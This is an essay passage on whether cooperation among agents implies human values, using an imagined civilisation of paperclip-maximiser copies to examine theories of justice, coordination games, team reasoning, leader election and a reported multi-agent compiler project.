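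### One agent in many bodies

A defender of the claim that cooperation implies human values can also deny that the copies cooperate at all. A cook who holds an onion with one hand and cuts it with the other is not cooperating with anyone. On this view, the copies are one agent in many bodies, and when one factory sends coal to another, the agent is moving its own coal. The civilisation would then show only that a single agent can be large and organised without having human values, which nobody disputes.

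Some definitions of cooperation support this reply. Kuipers (2022) defines cooperation as a relationship among agents that each have their own goals and must resolve conflicts between individual and collective goals. The copies have no such conflicts. Millidge observes that economics and game theory assume agents are indivisible, which may not be true of minds that can copy themselves and merge. He compares a mind made of many minds to an animal made of many cells, although he expects that some of the minds might start to reproduce for themselves, as cancer cells do.

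It is hard to say what makes many bodies one agent. Running the same program is not enough, since copies with an agent-relative goal would still fight over wire. Constant communication cannot be the criterion either, because copies on distant planets would have to act for hours on information the others lacked. They would be more like officials of one government in different cities than a cook's two hands.

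The remaining reason to treat the paperclip maximisers as one agent is their shared goal, but humans can share goals too. Suppose doctors from ten countries all want to wipe out a disease and don't care who gets the credit. They pass vaccines to whoever can use them best, without quarrelling. If their shared goal made them one agent, they wouldn't be cooperating, and few people would describe their campaign that way.

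A defender might answer that real doctors also care about their careers and families, so they are never completely one agent. This is reasonable, but it makes the difference a matter of degree. The more people's goals diverge, the more they need norms to restrain them. Human values then look like a way of managing conflict, and a population can cooperate on a large scale with very little conflict. The copies would build the same mines and factories whether they were called a society or a single agent.

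Excluding the copies does not by itself make the implication true by definition, because it could still be false of agents whose goals differ. A paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser might share an iron mine. Each would take all the iron if it could, but they have agreed to take half each, and a meter that neither can tamper with cuts off whichever takes more. They have goals of their own and have resolved a conflict between them, so they cooperate in Kuipers's sense. Neither cares about the other, and the meter makes lying about the iron pointless, so neither needs to be honest. A large enough population of such agents would be a counterexample to the claim that cooperation logically requires human values, and the "one agent" reply would not apply to it.

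The defender could say that this is not real cooperation either, because it involves no trust or goodwill. But that would make human values part of the meaning of "cooperation", so cooperation would imply them only by definition.

Stretching the term "human values" would similarly make the implication trivial. Alfano and colleagues explain that their theory is about the function of morality. Very different things can serve that function, just as very different utensils can serve for eating. Alfano and colleagues have human cooperation in mind, but if someone extended the theory to all agents and counted anything that makes cooperation work as a moral value, the copies' desire for paperclips would qualify.

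Cooperation also seems to explain morality more easily when researchers count fewer non-cooperative values as moral. *Questioning origins* (2025) argues that accounts of how morality evolved mix empirical claims with normative ones, citing Kumar and Campbell, who leave purity and authority out of the core moral norms. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) likewise criticises morality-as-cooperation for neglecting disgust and purity.

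A narrower claim remains, about what usually happens. If many agents have different goals and roughly equal power, deal with each other repeatedly, can cheat, and cannot calculate every consequence, the norms that keep them cooperating will tend to resemble human norms. This claim could be false, and the paperclip civilisation does not test it. Human societies are consistent with it, but their members all belong to one species and inherited the same social instincts.

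Hutchins (2024), in *Morality as Cooperation Part II*, defends a claim of this kind and suggests testing it with simulated agents. He assumes that agents have different goals and are tempted to defect, much as in the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, one agent wants paperclips, another wants profit and a third wants to preserve biodiversity. He argues that the group would not tolerate a paperclip maximiser that was willing to kill or subjugate the others, so the maximiser would have good reason to accept a moral code to avoid retaliation. The maximiser might then buy its steel from the profit-seeker and leave the others in peace, while still wanting only paperclips.

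## Whether beings who agree on everything need justice

David Hume thought that people who cared about everyone as much as about themselves would have no use for justice. John Rawls, an American political philosopher, thought much the same of saints who shared one ideal. Critics of the claim that cooperation implies human values can cite both philosophers, because the copies in the paperclip civilisation have no conflicts that would require justice. Defenders of the claim can cite them too, because most other cooperators do have such conflicts.

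### Hume on plenty and benevolence

Hume used "justice" narrowly, to mean mainly respect for property and the keeping of promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy* explains that he classed it as an artificial virtue, one that people invented, whereas kindness to friends comes naturally. He thought people have only "limited generosity", which favours family and friends over strangers. Affection can hold a small group together, but wider cooperation needs rules about who owns what and which promises bind.

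Hume supported this account in his *Treatise of Human Nature*, and again in his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*, by imagining cases where the ordinary conditions of life don't hold. Tebble (2016) sets out these cases in *On the Circumstances of Justice*. If nature supplied everything in abundance, nobody would need rules of property. In desperate scarcity, people would set the rules aside to save themselves. If everyone felt as much affection for others as for themselves, "justice and injustice would be equally unknown among mankind". In a society of ruffians who cared only for themselves, justice would be impossible. Justice therefore has a place only where goods are moderately scarce and people are moderately generous.

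The copies do not fit neatly into any of Hume's cases. They can never have abundance, because any spare metal could become another paperclip. But extreme scarcity would not end their cooperation, since they would work out together which of them to melt down. They are as indifferent to one another's welfare as ruffians, but they have nothing to fight about. Hume thought that enough benevolence would make justice useless by putting "much nobler virtues" in its place, but justice is useless among the copies even though no nobler virtue has replaced it.

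Hume's cases vary how much people care about one another, which among humans largely determines how far their aims conflict. The copies' aims don't conflict, even though the copies don't care about one another.

### Rawls's association of saints

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1971) called Hume's conditions the circumstances of justice and described them as the normal conditions that make human cooperation both possible and necessary. People have a common interest in cooperating, because everyone lives better that way than alone. They also have a conflict of interest, because each prefers a larger share of what they produce together, and they need principles of justice to settle the shares.

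Some of Rawls's circumstances of justice are facts about the world. Many people live in the same territory, none is strong enough to dominate the rest, and all are open to attack. Resources are scarce enough that people want more than there is, but not so scarce that joint ventures are bound to fail. Other circumstances are facts about the people. They have different plans of life, which lead them to make conflicting claims on the same resources. They also have limited knowledge and biased judgement, so they hold different religious, philosophical and political beliefs. Rawls summarised the circumstances by saying that they hold whenever people make conflicting claims to the division of social advantages under moderate scarcity. Without them there would be no occasion for justice, just as there would be no occasion for physical courage without the threat of injury or death.

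Rawls claimed to add nothing essential to Hume, but he did not assume that people's conflicting claims are selfish. Two people who each want to devote the same valley to their own god may want nothing for themselves and still be unable to agree. Rawls observed that the ideals of saints can be as irreconcilably opposed as any other interests. Tebble sees this as a real departure from Hume, with disagreement about ends replacing limited generosity as the reason people need justice.

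Rawls then imagined an association of saints who do share a common ideal. He wrote that disputes about justice would not occur among them. Each would work selflessly for the one end that their religion set, and reference to this end "would settle every question of right". He left open whether such a community could exist, and he assumed that its end was clearly defined.

The argument depends on the saints' agreement rather than their holiness, so it also applies to the paperclip civilisation. The copies' shared goal is also clearer than that of most religions. They would use it to decide who gets the last tonne of steel, just as they use it to decide who gets the spool of wire.

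The copies face scarcity but have no conflict of ends. The philosopher G. A. Cohen pointed to the opposite case, in which people have plenty of everything but still disagree about what to do with it. Tebble illustrates this with an imaginary land called Cornucopia. One faith there requires its followers to build a particular temple, a second requires a different temple and forbids the first, and a third forbids all temples. More resources would not resolve this dispute. If the people of Cornucopia need justice and the copies do not, conflict of ends explains the need for justice better than scarcity does.

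A clearly defined end determines which outcomes are better, but not which actions will bring them about. Two copies that have surveyed different sides of a hill may disagree about where to dig. Rawls included limited knowledge among the circumstances of justice because it leads humans to different doctrines about how to live. Among the copies, it would lead only to different estimates of how many paperclips a plan would produce. Rawls claimed that the saints would have no disputes about justice, which leaves room for many disputes about practical questions such as where to mine.

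### Conflicts of interest in biology

The zoologist Richard Alexander gave a biological version of the same idea in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987). He held that an organism's interests lie in passing on its genes. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so almost every individual is genetically unique and therefore has slightly different interests from everyone else. He argued that moral systems exist because these interests conflict.

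Members of a clone have the same genes, so Alexander expected no conflict among them. He knew of no reports of such conflict in species that had long reproduced asexually, and he pointed to aphids, some of which die defending the rest of their clone. He also predicted that nine-banded armadillo littermates, which all develop from a single egg, would compete with each other only where they might mistake an outsider for a littermate. Nobody had yet studied the social life of armadillos closely enough to check.

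Alexander thought conflict was necessary for morality but not sufficient. Two trees that sprout in the same patch of gravel compete for space, but no ethical question arises. Humans, however, can recognise one another, remember what others have done and make rules. Someone who helps a neighbour may later receive help from a third person who saw or heard about it. Alexander called this indirect reciprocity and thought moral systems consist of it. He believed that war and rivalry between human groups drove its development, because a group needed unity to survive but its members' interests only partly coincided.

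The copies have no outside rivals and no conflicting interests among themselves. Rivals alone would not give them a morality. If a fleet of staple maximisers arrived, the copies would fight together and need no rule against desertion. On Alexander's account, outside pressure produces moral rules only in a group whose members could gain by letting the others down.

Alexander's evidence about clones is thin. The absence of reports of conflict may mean that few people had looked, and he said in advance that he would want to check any such report for other explanations. Biologists have since observed policing in colonies of clonal ants. The comparison is also only an analogy, because aphids share genes and the copies share a goal, but it does suggest that history matters. Alexander limited his claim to species that had been asexual for a very long time, because a long history of genetic individuality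 leads animals to behave as though their interests were unique. Newly made human clones would probably still quarrel like humans, but the paperclip maximisers have no such ancestry.

### Kavka's angels

James Madison wrote in defence of the United States Constitution that "if men were angels, no government would be necessary". Kavka (1995), in *Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government*, argued that Madison was wrong. Kavka defined a government as a body that claims the sole right to use force and has enough power to maintain that claim. His morally perfect people always act on their moral beliefs, but they have limited minds.

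Kavka begins his argument by noting that even the most conscientious people may disagree about how far a moral principle extends, what a moral term means or how a principle applies to a particular case. Suppose one angel believes a river must run free for the sake of the fish, and another believes the village must dam it to feed the poor. Neither is selfish, but each believes it would be wrong to give way.

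Kavka argued that even angels might fail to compromise, because some would care more about other moral principles than about agreement, and their attitude would spread. In a made-up example, each angel scores an outcome by how far it achieves what that angel thinks right: 4 if its own view prevails, 2 for a compromise, 1 for a deadlock and 0 if it gives way. An angel that refuses to compromise scores 4 instead of 2 against a compromiser, and 1 instead of 0 against another that refuses. The angels therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, even though none of them is selfish. If newcomers imitate whoever is most successful, the uncompromising angels take over, and everyone scores 1 when they could have scored 2.

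Kavka adapted this model from Richard Dawkins's account of "suckers" and "cheats" among animals. He also considered angels he called avengers, who, like Dawkins's "grudgers", refuse to compromise with those who have refused them before. Avengers can compete successfully once they are common, but Kavka acknowledged that over a very long time a population might alternate between avengers and uncompromisers. Guardians, another possible type, shun anyone who will not compromise, even if they were not the victims themselves.

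Angels might instead promise in advance to accept an arbitrator's rulings. Kavka answered that an angel that valued something above keeping promises would either decline to promise or break its word when that higher value was at stake. If somebody forced the losers to comply, the arbitrator would amount to a government. He thought a government could end such disputes because each side could then rely on the other to honour a settlement, and because the threat of punishment would give even a stubborn angel a reason to yield.

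This argument has met with scepticism. A post on the political philosophy blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians raises the question of why people would need a state if they never wanted to do anything unjust and would pay for public goods voluntarily. An angel that would rather fight than accept a fair ruling may not be morally perfect. It might also reject the result of an election, and then a government would only give the angels something new to fight over.

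Whether or not Kavka is right about angels, most of his argument does not apply to the copies. His angels score the same outcome differently because they hold different moral views. If one copy gives the dam a score of 4, every copy with the same information gives it the same score. Compromise also has no special appeal for the copies. If one plan yields a million paperclips, another yields two million and a mixture yields less than either, no copy wants the mixture.

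The copies can still disagree about facts. Those that can pool their evidence will usually resolve the disagreement, since they run the same program on the same data. But copies on distant planets may have to act before they can do so, and two of them might each claim the same shipment of steel, convinced that they could use it better. They would benefit from someone whose decision is final, and might want that decision-maker to be able to lock a mistaken copy out of the warehouse. But a copy that lost the decision would not feel that it had betrayed a principle, and it would stop objecting once it saw evidence that it had been wrong.

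### Rules without conflicting ends

Hume's example of draining a meadow in the *Treatise* illustrates two separate reasons for having rules. Two neighbours who own the meadow together can easily agree to drain it, but a thousand people cannot. So many people struggle to work out a complicated plan, and each looks for an excuse to leave the work and expense to the others. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximiser would have no wish to shirk, but they would still have to work out the plan.

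Legal philosophers have drawn the same distinction in discussing angels. Lukina (2026), in *Angels, Demons, Us*, compares accounts by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz and the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. Raz thought that angels would need law even though they would obey it without threats. They would need a legislature because they may disagree about values and policies, courts to interpret its rules, and a way to put right accidental damage because they can make mistakes. Lukina relates Raz's view to three practical benefits of authority: it can draw on expert knowledge, coordinate people's actions and save them time deliberating.

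The copies do not disagree about values, but all three practical benefits would still be useful to them. A copy with data from the whole planet can direct copies that see only their own mines. If copies drive lorries, they need to know which side of the road to use. A standing rule about which factories to repair first saves them from working out the answer after every breakdown. Courts might also be useful, for example to decide whether "deliver by the end of the year" refers to the sender's planet or the receiver's. Remedies for accidents would be quite different from human ones. A copy that wrecked another's furnace would owe it nothing, and spare parts would go wherever they would produce the most paperclips.

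Aquinas's angels are a closer parallel to the copies than Raz's, because they all serve one end, God. They cannot sin, and they make no mistakes within their natural knowledge. Aquinas still ranked them, with angels of more general understanding guiding those of weaker intellect. He thought sinless humans would also have needed leaders, because some people know more than others, and because many people seek many things while someone has to look after the common good. Only the difference in knowledge applies to the copies, which begin with identical minds but soon have different experiences.

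Aquinas also believed that demons have a hierarchy, in which the weaker submit to the stronger to further their shared war on humanity and on God's justice. Lukina argues that he would not have counted their rules, even a harmless one about traffic, as law in the full sense, because the rules do not serve the common good. Raz would have been willing to call such a rule law. Either way, angels, demons and copies would all find traffic rules useful, so the presence of such rules in a society is no evidence that its members have human values.

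### The risk of being let down

Peter Vanderschraaf gives a different account of when justice is necessary in *The Circumstances of Justice* (2006), and at first sight it seems to include the copies. He objects to the account philosophers usually attribute to Hume, partly because the prisoner's dilemma satisfies its conditions even though justice is impossible there. He replaces it with two game-theoretic conditions. The parties must have several optimal conventions they could reach if they all contributed to a joint gain, and anyone who contributes must risk being let down if the others do not.

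Suppose that ten copies could build a smelter at either of two equally good sites, one north and one south. Each would have to stop work for a while and make 1,000 fewer paperclips, and the finished smelter would add 50,000. If all ten go to the same site, the civilisation gains a net 40,000 paperclips. If they split up, neither site has enough workers and the civilisation loses 10,000. There are two optimal conventions, and a copy that goes north while the others stay at home wastes 1,000 paperclips. Both of Vanderschraaf's conditions, taken literally, therefore hold.

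Rawls similarly thought that people with a shared sense of justice would do their part only if they could be reasonably sure that enough others would do theirs, so they would still need the state to enforce rules. A person who pays towards a dam that never gets built may feel cheated by neighbours who kept their money. The copy that went north has no such complaint, because the others gained nothing at its expense, and all of them have fewer paperclips than they could have had. The risk of failing to coordinate in this way is a real difficulty for a civilisation whose members share one goal, but preventing it depends more on better planning and signals than on fair shares.

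Vanderschraaf's discussion of angels supports this reading. As Tebble reports, he considers perfectly selfless survivors of a shipwreck who have a little food. Each is tempted to leave it all for the others, but they would starve if everyone did so, so they agree to divide it. Vanderschraaf concludes that justice requires a moderate conflict of interests, and that the interests may be selfish, selfless or somewhere in between. The survivors have such a conflict because each puts the others' lives first, so they want different people to eat. Shipwrecked copies, by contrast, would all want the food or battery power to go to whichever of them would later make the most paperclips, and they could toss a coin if two distributions were equally good.

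Tebble argues that people would need justice even if they were unanimous. He holds that no central authority could gather all the knowledge relevant to deciding how to use what cooperation produces. Much of that knowledge stays with individuals, who need rules that let them act on it while coordinating with everyone else. This argument applies to the copies as well as to humans, since a copy on one planet can share a goal with the copies on another without knowing what their furnaces are doing.

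The copies might respond by putting each mine under the control of the copy that knows it best and telling the others not to interfere. This would look like property from outside, and it might even require something like the discipline that Hume associated with justice. If a neighbour had already promised its ore to a third factory, a copy that took the ore for another use might do more harm than good. The copies would therefore have a reason to respect boundaries and keep commitments even when breaking them looked useful in a particular case.

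But the copy in charge of a mine would hold it as a manager holds a departmental budget, and would hand it over to a better manager as readily as the copy in the idle factory gave up its coal. Hume's rules of property protect owners from people who want their goods for other purposes, while the copies' rules would protect a plan from disruption. Someone could call both justice, since both limit what agents may interfere with, but only Hume's rules concern treating people fairly.

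### Injustice without a dispute

Agreement might also conceal injustice. When the copies scrap one of their number for its metal, none of them objects, so they fit Rawls's description of saints among whom no disputes about justice occur. They may still have treated the scrapped copy unjustly. Cohen raised a general difficulty of this kind for Hume and Rawls by distinguishing when justice is possible and necessary from what justice is. A critic who follows him could say that the copies are unjust even though they have no use for rules of justice.

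Hope (2010), in *The Circumstances of Justice*, defends the use of such circumstances in moral argument. He holds that any plausible account of how people should deliberate must guide their actions and be informed by the world they live in. Some features of that world are so basic that no plausible theory of justice can assume them away. If so, principles of justice are for agents who face conflicting claims, and it is unclear how they could apply to copies who face none. A human onlooker could still think that the scrapped copy deserved better, particularly if it could suffer.

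Hope also defends Hume against Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum by denying that Hume built a conception of justice as mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice. On that conception, justice is a bargain from which each party gains. It would exclude the copies, because a copy has no private advantage to bargain for. It would also be hard to apply to selfless saints whose ideals conflict, although Rawls thought such conflicts the most tragic of all. If Hope is right, the copies' lack of self-interest does not by itself put them beyond justice. If they are beyond it, that is because no copy wants anything that another would refuse.

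## Whether a shared goal makes coordination easy

Agents who want exactly the same thing can still fail to act together, as the ten copies do if they go to different smelter sites. If this happened often, the civilisation would cooperate less well than described. If the copies needed rules to prevent it, some of those rules might resemble human norms.

### Whiff and Poof

Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) imagines two agents, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and must decide whether to push it. Neither can influence the other's choice. Regan was examining act-utilitarianism, the view that each person should do whatever has the best consequences. He left open which consequences count as good, so the numbers he assigned to the outcomes can stand for millions of paperclips.

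| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

Whiff and Poof end up with 10 million paperclips if both push their buttons, 6 million if neither does, and none if only one does. Each should therefore do whatever the other does, so "both push" and "neither pushes" are both equilibria. When neither pushes, each agent has done the best he could given what the other did, yet they have 4 million fewer paperclips than if both had pushed.

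Regan argued that this holds generally. If a group achieves the best outcome open to it, every member has acted for the best, but the members can all act for the best and still miss that outcome. Parfit's point that a common aim cannot be self-defeating is therefore weaker than it may sound, because following the aim successfully does not guarantee the best result.

Whiff's best choice depends on the probability *p* that Poof pushes. Pushing yields an average of 10*p* million paperclips and not pushing yields 6(1 − *p*) million, so pushing is better when *p* is above 3/8. A copy that fits Arbital's definition of a paperclip maximiser exactly, but thinks the other copy has only a 30% chance of pushing, will not push, because it expects 3 million paperclips from pushing and 4.2 million from not pushing.

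Regan argued that if agents with no information treat each other's choices as equally likely, they coordinate only by luck. In the original case, each would expect 5 from pushing and 3 from not pushing, so both would push. Suppose instead that Whiff pushing alone produced 5 rather than 0, with everything else unchanged. Whiff would still push, but Poof would expect 5 from pushing and 5.5 from not pushing. Whiff would therefore push alone, and they would get 5, less than if neither had pushed.

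The philosopher J. L. Mackie was more optimistic about a similar example. He pointed out that the players are allies, unlike the opponents in most of game theory. He thought that if each is rational and well-meaning, understands the situation and knows that the other does too, they "will rationally choose actions that will lead to a utility peak".

Regan agreed that in some sense it is obvious that both should push, but he denied that this follows from the principle that each should act for the best. If Poof fails to push for any reason, that principle requires Whiff not to push either. Mackie had not noticed that a second, worse equilibrium creates this difficulty. Regan added that even an agreement to push would not settle the matter, because each has acted for the best whether both keep it or both break it.

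Mackie is probably right about what two sensible people would do, but Regan is right that wanting the highest total does not explain how they would do it. Besides its goal, a paperclip maximiser therefore needs a way to choose between equilibria and a reason to expect the other copies to choose the same one.

### Asking what "we" should do

Regan's own solution was a theory he called cooperative utilitarianism. Each agent identifies the others who are willing and able to cooperate, works out how the non-cooperators will behave, and does her part in the best plan for the cooperators given that behaviour. Whiff and Poof would recognise each other as cooperators, see that pushing together is their best plan, and push. Regan contrasted this with act-utilitarianism, in which each agent treats other people's behaviour as fixed.

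These instructions appear circular. To know whether Poof is cooperating, Whiff must know whether Poof regards Whiff as cooperating, which depends on what Poof thinks Whiff thinks, and so on. Regan devised a procedure that resolves this circularity and proved that it takes a finite number of steps. He also proved that all the agents who follow it successfully will recognise one another and produce the best results they can as a group. The proof does not help well-meaning agents who make mistakes, so if Whiff and Poof each wrongly take the other for a non-cooperator, they may still end up with 6. Copies that can check one another's programs should make this mistake less often than people do.

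The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden and the philosopher Natalie Gold developed a related idea, team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will probably do?" She picks the combination of actions that is best for the group and does her part. Bacharach thought people reason this way when they come to see themselves as members of a group. Sugden put more weight on assurance, meaning that each member has reason to believe the others are reasoning the same way.

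Bacharach also allowed for members who fail to do so, and this can change what the team should do. Suppose each paperclip copy works properly with probability *w*, independently of the other, and that a faulty copy never pushes. If the plan is for working copies to push, the expected total is 10*w*² + 6(1 − *w*)², which is more than 6 only if *w* is above 3/4. When *w* is 1/2, the plan yields only 4, less than the 6 the copies would get by leaving the buttons alone. But a working copy that reasoned as an individual, and assumed that the other would push if it worked, would still push, because the 1/2 chance of the other pushing is above the 3/8 needed to make pushing the better choice. Team reasoning and individual reasoning can therefore lead to different actions even when agents have exactly the same goal.

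This "we" need not be a human value, though a defender of the claim that cooperation implies human values might regard it as one. People often think as a team because they feel that they belong to one, but the copies could do so without that feeling. Their "we" could be a list of machines that run the same program, which they would consult because doing so leads to more paperclips.

### Exact copies

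Regan rejected an argument that would make pushing the automatic choice. In this argument, Whiff reasons that Poof will push if Whiff does and won't if Whiff doesn't, so Whiff should push. Regan objected that Whiff is treating his own choice as if it determined Poof's, and nothing in the example justifies that.

For exact copies, something close to Whiff's assumption is true. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so two machines running it will make the same choice if they have the same information. Neither choice causes the other, and philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat this match as a reason for acting. But a programmer who writes one program for both machines can ignore this dispute, because she is choosing between a total of 10 and a total of 6.

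Being alike also helps copies choose the same plan when several are equally good, because whatever stands out to one copy will stand out to another. Regan drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's work on such cues. If two people will win a prize by both writing "heads" or both writing "tails" without conferring, they will usually succeed, because "heads" stands out and each expects the other to notice this.

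Copies can even do better than people when there is no cue. In one of Regan's examples, two agents gain 3 if both choose the second option or both choose the third, 2 if both choose the first, and nothing if their choices differ. People who have no useful way to distinguish the second option from the third should choose the first, because trying for 3 would succeed only half the time and yield 1.5 on average. Two exact copies could choose one of the better options and be sure of matching, provided both receive the same description of the options. If the better options are two sites, and one copy's map lists the northern site first while the other's lists the southern site first, the rule "pick the first good site" will send them to different places.

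Copies that improve their strategy gradually may still settle on a poor one. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022), in *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, studied teams whose members share both a payoff and a strategy. They call a shared strategy locally optimal if the members cannot improve it by all making the same small change. They proved that when a strategy is locally optimal, no member can improve the result by changing alone, however large the change. In outline, if one member could improve the result by switching to another action, each member could instead switch with a tiny probability. Nearly always, at most one would switch, so the average result would improve, which means the original strategy was not locally optimal.

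The theorem implies that shared strategies are reliable, but also that bad ones are hard to escape. If Whiff and Poof both push with probability *p*, their expected total is 10*p*² + 6(1 − *p*)², which is lowest at *p* = 3/8 and rises on either side. Copies that start below 3/8 and make small improvements will move towards never pushing, which gives a total of 6. No copy can then raise the total by itself, so the copies will stay there unless at least two change together.

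### Different jobs for identical copies

Similarity becomes a handicap when the best plan requires copies to do different things. In another of Regan's examples, the total is 3 if both agents push, 4 if exactly one does and 0 if neither does. Suppose pushing means going to repair a broken furnace, and not pushing means staying to mine ore. One repairer is enough, but if neither goes, nothing gets made. Two identical deterministic copies with the same information will either both go or both stay, so the most they can achieve is 3.

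They can do slightly better by choosing at random. If each goes with probability *q*, the expected total is 3*q*² + 8*q*(1 − *q*), which peaks at 3.2 when *q* is 80%. To get 4 reliably, they need something that distinguishes them from each other. Regan noted that one lucky success can be enough if the situation recurs, because each agent can repeat what it did before.

Choosing at random works less often as the number of jobs grows. If five copies each pick one of five jobs at random, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible combinations, and only 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 of them fill every job. The copies succeed 3.8% of the time. If they started over after each failure, they would need about 26 attempts on average. They would finish sooner if any copy that had a job to itself kept it while the others chose again, but they would need to see who is doing what.

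Sometimes identical copies should not try to divide the work. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that earn 1 if they all choose action *a*, very slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses *b* and the other nine choose *c*, and nothing otherwise. If each robot chose *b* with probability 1/10 and *c* otherwise, exactly one would choose *b* only about 39% of the time, and no other probability would do better. Robots without labels to tell them apart should therefore all choose *a*.

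Emmons and colleagues also showed that strategies relying on chance are fragile. They imagine two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. With no way to tell themselves apart, each should toss a fair coin, for an average of 1.5. While one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other's choice doesn't affect that average. But if one favours the home group even slightly, the other should always serve the work group.

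Apart from some special cases, this fragility affects every locally optimal shared strategy that involves chance. Emmons and colleagues looked for the best shared strategy in randomly generated games with two to five players and as many actions, and it involved chance in 36% to 60% of them, depending on the size of the game. They warn that a small error by one agent can give another a reason to abandon the shared strategy. The fragility may also help copies that can observe one another, because a small accidental difference could grow into a division of labour.

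### Electing a leader

The copies could stop guessing if one of them assigned the jobs, but first they would have to choose which one. Computer scientists call this problem leader election. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that it has no deterministic solution for identical processors arranged in a ring, because the processors can never become different from one another. They all begin in the same state, so in every round they send and receive the same messages, do the same calculation and end in the same state, as the lecture notes *Leader Election* explain. James Aspnes writes in his *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) that as soon as one processor declares itself the leader, all the others do too.

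Processors usually elect a leader by using either labels or chance. If every processor has its own serial number, the one with the highest number can lead. Without serial numbers, they may still be able to use the layout of their network. Dereniowski and Pelc (2012), in *Leader Election for Anonymous Asynchronous Agents in Arbitrary Networks*, studied identical agents moving around a network whose junctions have no names, and found that only differences in their starting positions can single one of them out. *The Topology of Randomized Symmetry-Breaking Distributed Computing* (2021) mentions that two groups of processors, with each member linked to everyone in the other group, can elect a leader only if the sizes of the groups have no common factor. This works for groups of two and three but not for groups of two and four.

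In *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, Itai and Rodeh showed how processors in a ring can use chance to choose a leader. In each round, each of the *a* remaining processors becomes a candidate with probability 1/*a*. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several candidates, only they go on to the next round, and if there are none, all *a* processors try again. This takes two rounds on average for two processors and approaches about 2.44 as the ring grows. A billion copies would therefore need hardly more rounds than two, although each round would last longer because messages must travel all the way round the ring.

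For this method to work, the processors must know how many of them there are, and their choices must be independent. Copies that start the same random-number generator from the same seed would always make the same choice, so they would all stand as candidates or all withdraw. Even with independent choices, no deadline is certain to be long enough, because an unlucky run can always continue.

Angluin's theorem does not prevent paperclip maximisers on different planets from choosing a leader, because they have different locations and could easily have serial numbers. But a difference is useful only if the copies treat it in the same way. If half thought the highest serial number should lead and half thought the lowest should, they would have two leaders.

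### Scattered information

Even with clear roles, the copies would know different things. The economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner founded team theory, which studies groups whose members share one payoff but have different information. It covers what each member should find out, whom they should tell and what rule they should follow.

Suppose two mines supply a furnace that can take one load a day. Each morning, each mine has rich or poor ore with equal probability, and only the copy at that mine knows which. A rich load makes 4,000 paperclips and a poor one makes 2,000. If both mines send a load, the furnace jams and makes nothing.

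If both copies follow the rule "send when your ore is rich", exactly one load arrives half the time, and the average is 2,000 paperclips a day. No other rule that both follow independently does better. If one mine always sends and the other never does, the average rises to 3,000. It rises to 3,500 if the first mine sends only when its ore is rich and tells the second each morning, so that the second can send whenever the first does not. The daily message therefore adds 500 paperclips a day. A reply would add nothing, because the copies would also average 3,500 if both knew everything.

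Planning becomes much harder when the copies must act many times, because a complete plan has to specify what each copy will do after every sequence of observations it might make. Suppose a copy chooses between two actions at each step and then makes one of two observations. Its plan for three steps covers 7 possible situations, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible plans. Its plan for five steps covers 31 situations, so there are more than 2 billion. For two copies with five steps each, there are more than 4 billion billion pairs of plans.

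Bernstein and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this kind of growth in every case. In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), first presented in 2000, they studied two or more agents that share a reward but each observe only part of the situation. They showed that deciding whether such a team can reach a given expected reward within a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, which can multiply each time the problem gets a little bigger. Some problems in NEXP have been proved to have no polynomial-time method, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The team problem is at least as hard as these, so it has no such method either, and this does not depend on any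 unproved conjecture.

Planning with an incomplete view is easier for one agent than for two who have seen different things. A single agent can sum up everything it has seen in one set of probabilities about the state of the world. Two agents have no such common summary, so each must consider what the other may have seen and how the other will react to it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the extra difficulty of decentralised planning to the lack of a common summary, and adds that a channel that made every observation public would remove that difficulty.

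Being able to send messages does not by itself make coordination easy. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, found that allowing communication did not change the worst case for any of the easier kinds of team problem they examined. A message may use up resources, arrive late or be incomplete, whereas a channel that makes everything public gives all the agents the same information. Copies in one factory might come close to having such a channel, but message delays would rule it out for copies on different planets.

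These results limit how well the civilisation could work, but they don't give humans an advantage. Information is scattered in human organisations too, and their members also have private interests. The results apply to the hardest cases and to optimal plans, and Goldman and Zilberstein found methods that solve some useful kinds of problem in polynomial time.

### Teams of one AI model

Developers now use large teams of agents, all copies of one AI model, to work on a single project. In February 2026 Anthropic described how 16 copies of its model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. According to InfoQ (2026), Nicholas Carlini, who ran the project, let each copy decide what to do instead of appointing a coordinating agent, and a copy would usually take up the "next most obvious" problem. According to slides from UT Austin, a copy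 claimed a task by writing its name in a file that the others could see.

This worked well while there were hundreds of separate tests to fix, since each copy could take a different one. It stopped working when the copies tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, because that was in effect a single task. Every copy hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Carlini then had each copy compile a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the rest with the new one, so different copies found different bugs. He also gave some copies specialised jobs.

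Sixteen human programmers with no assigned tasks might also have collided over one bug that blocked everything. But the copies' similarity probably made the collisions worse, because what is obvious to one copy is likely to be obvious to the others. The same similarity that would help Whiff and Poof both push their buttons also leads a whole team of copies to work on the same bug.

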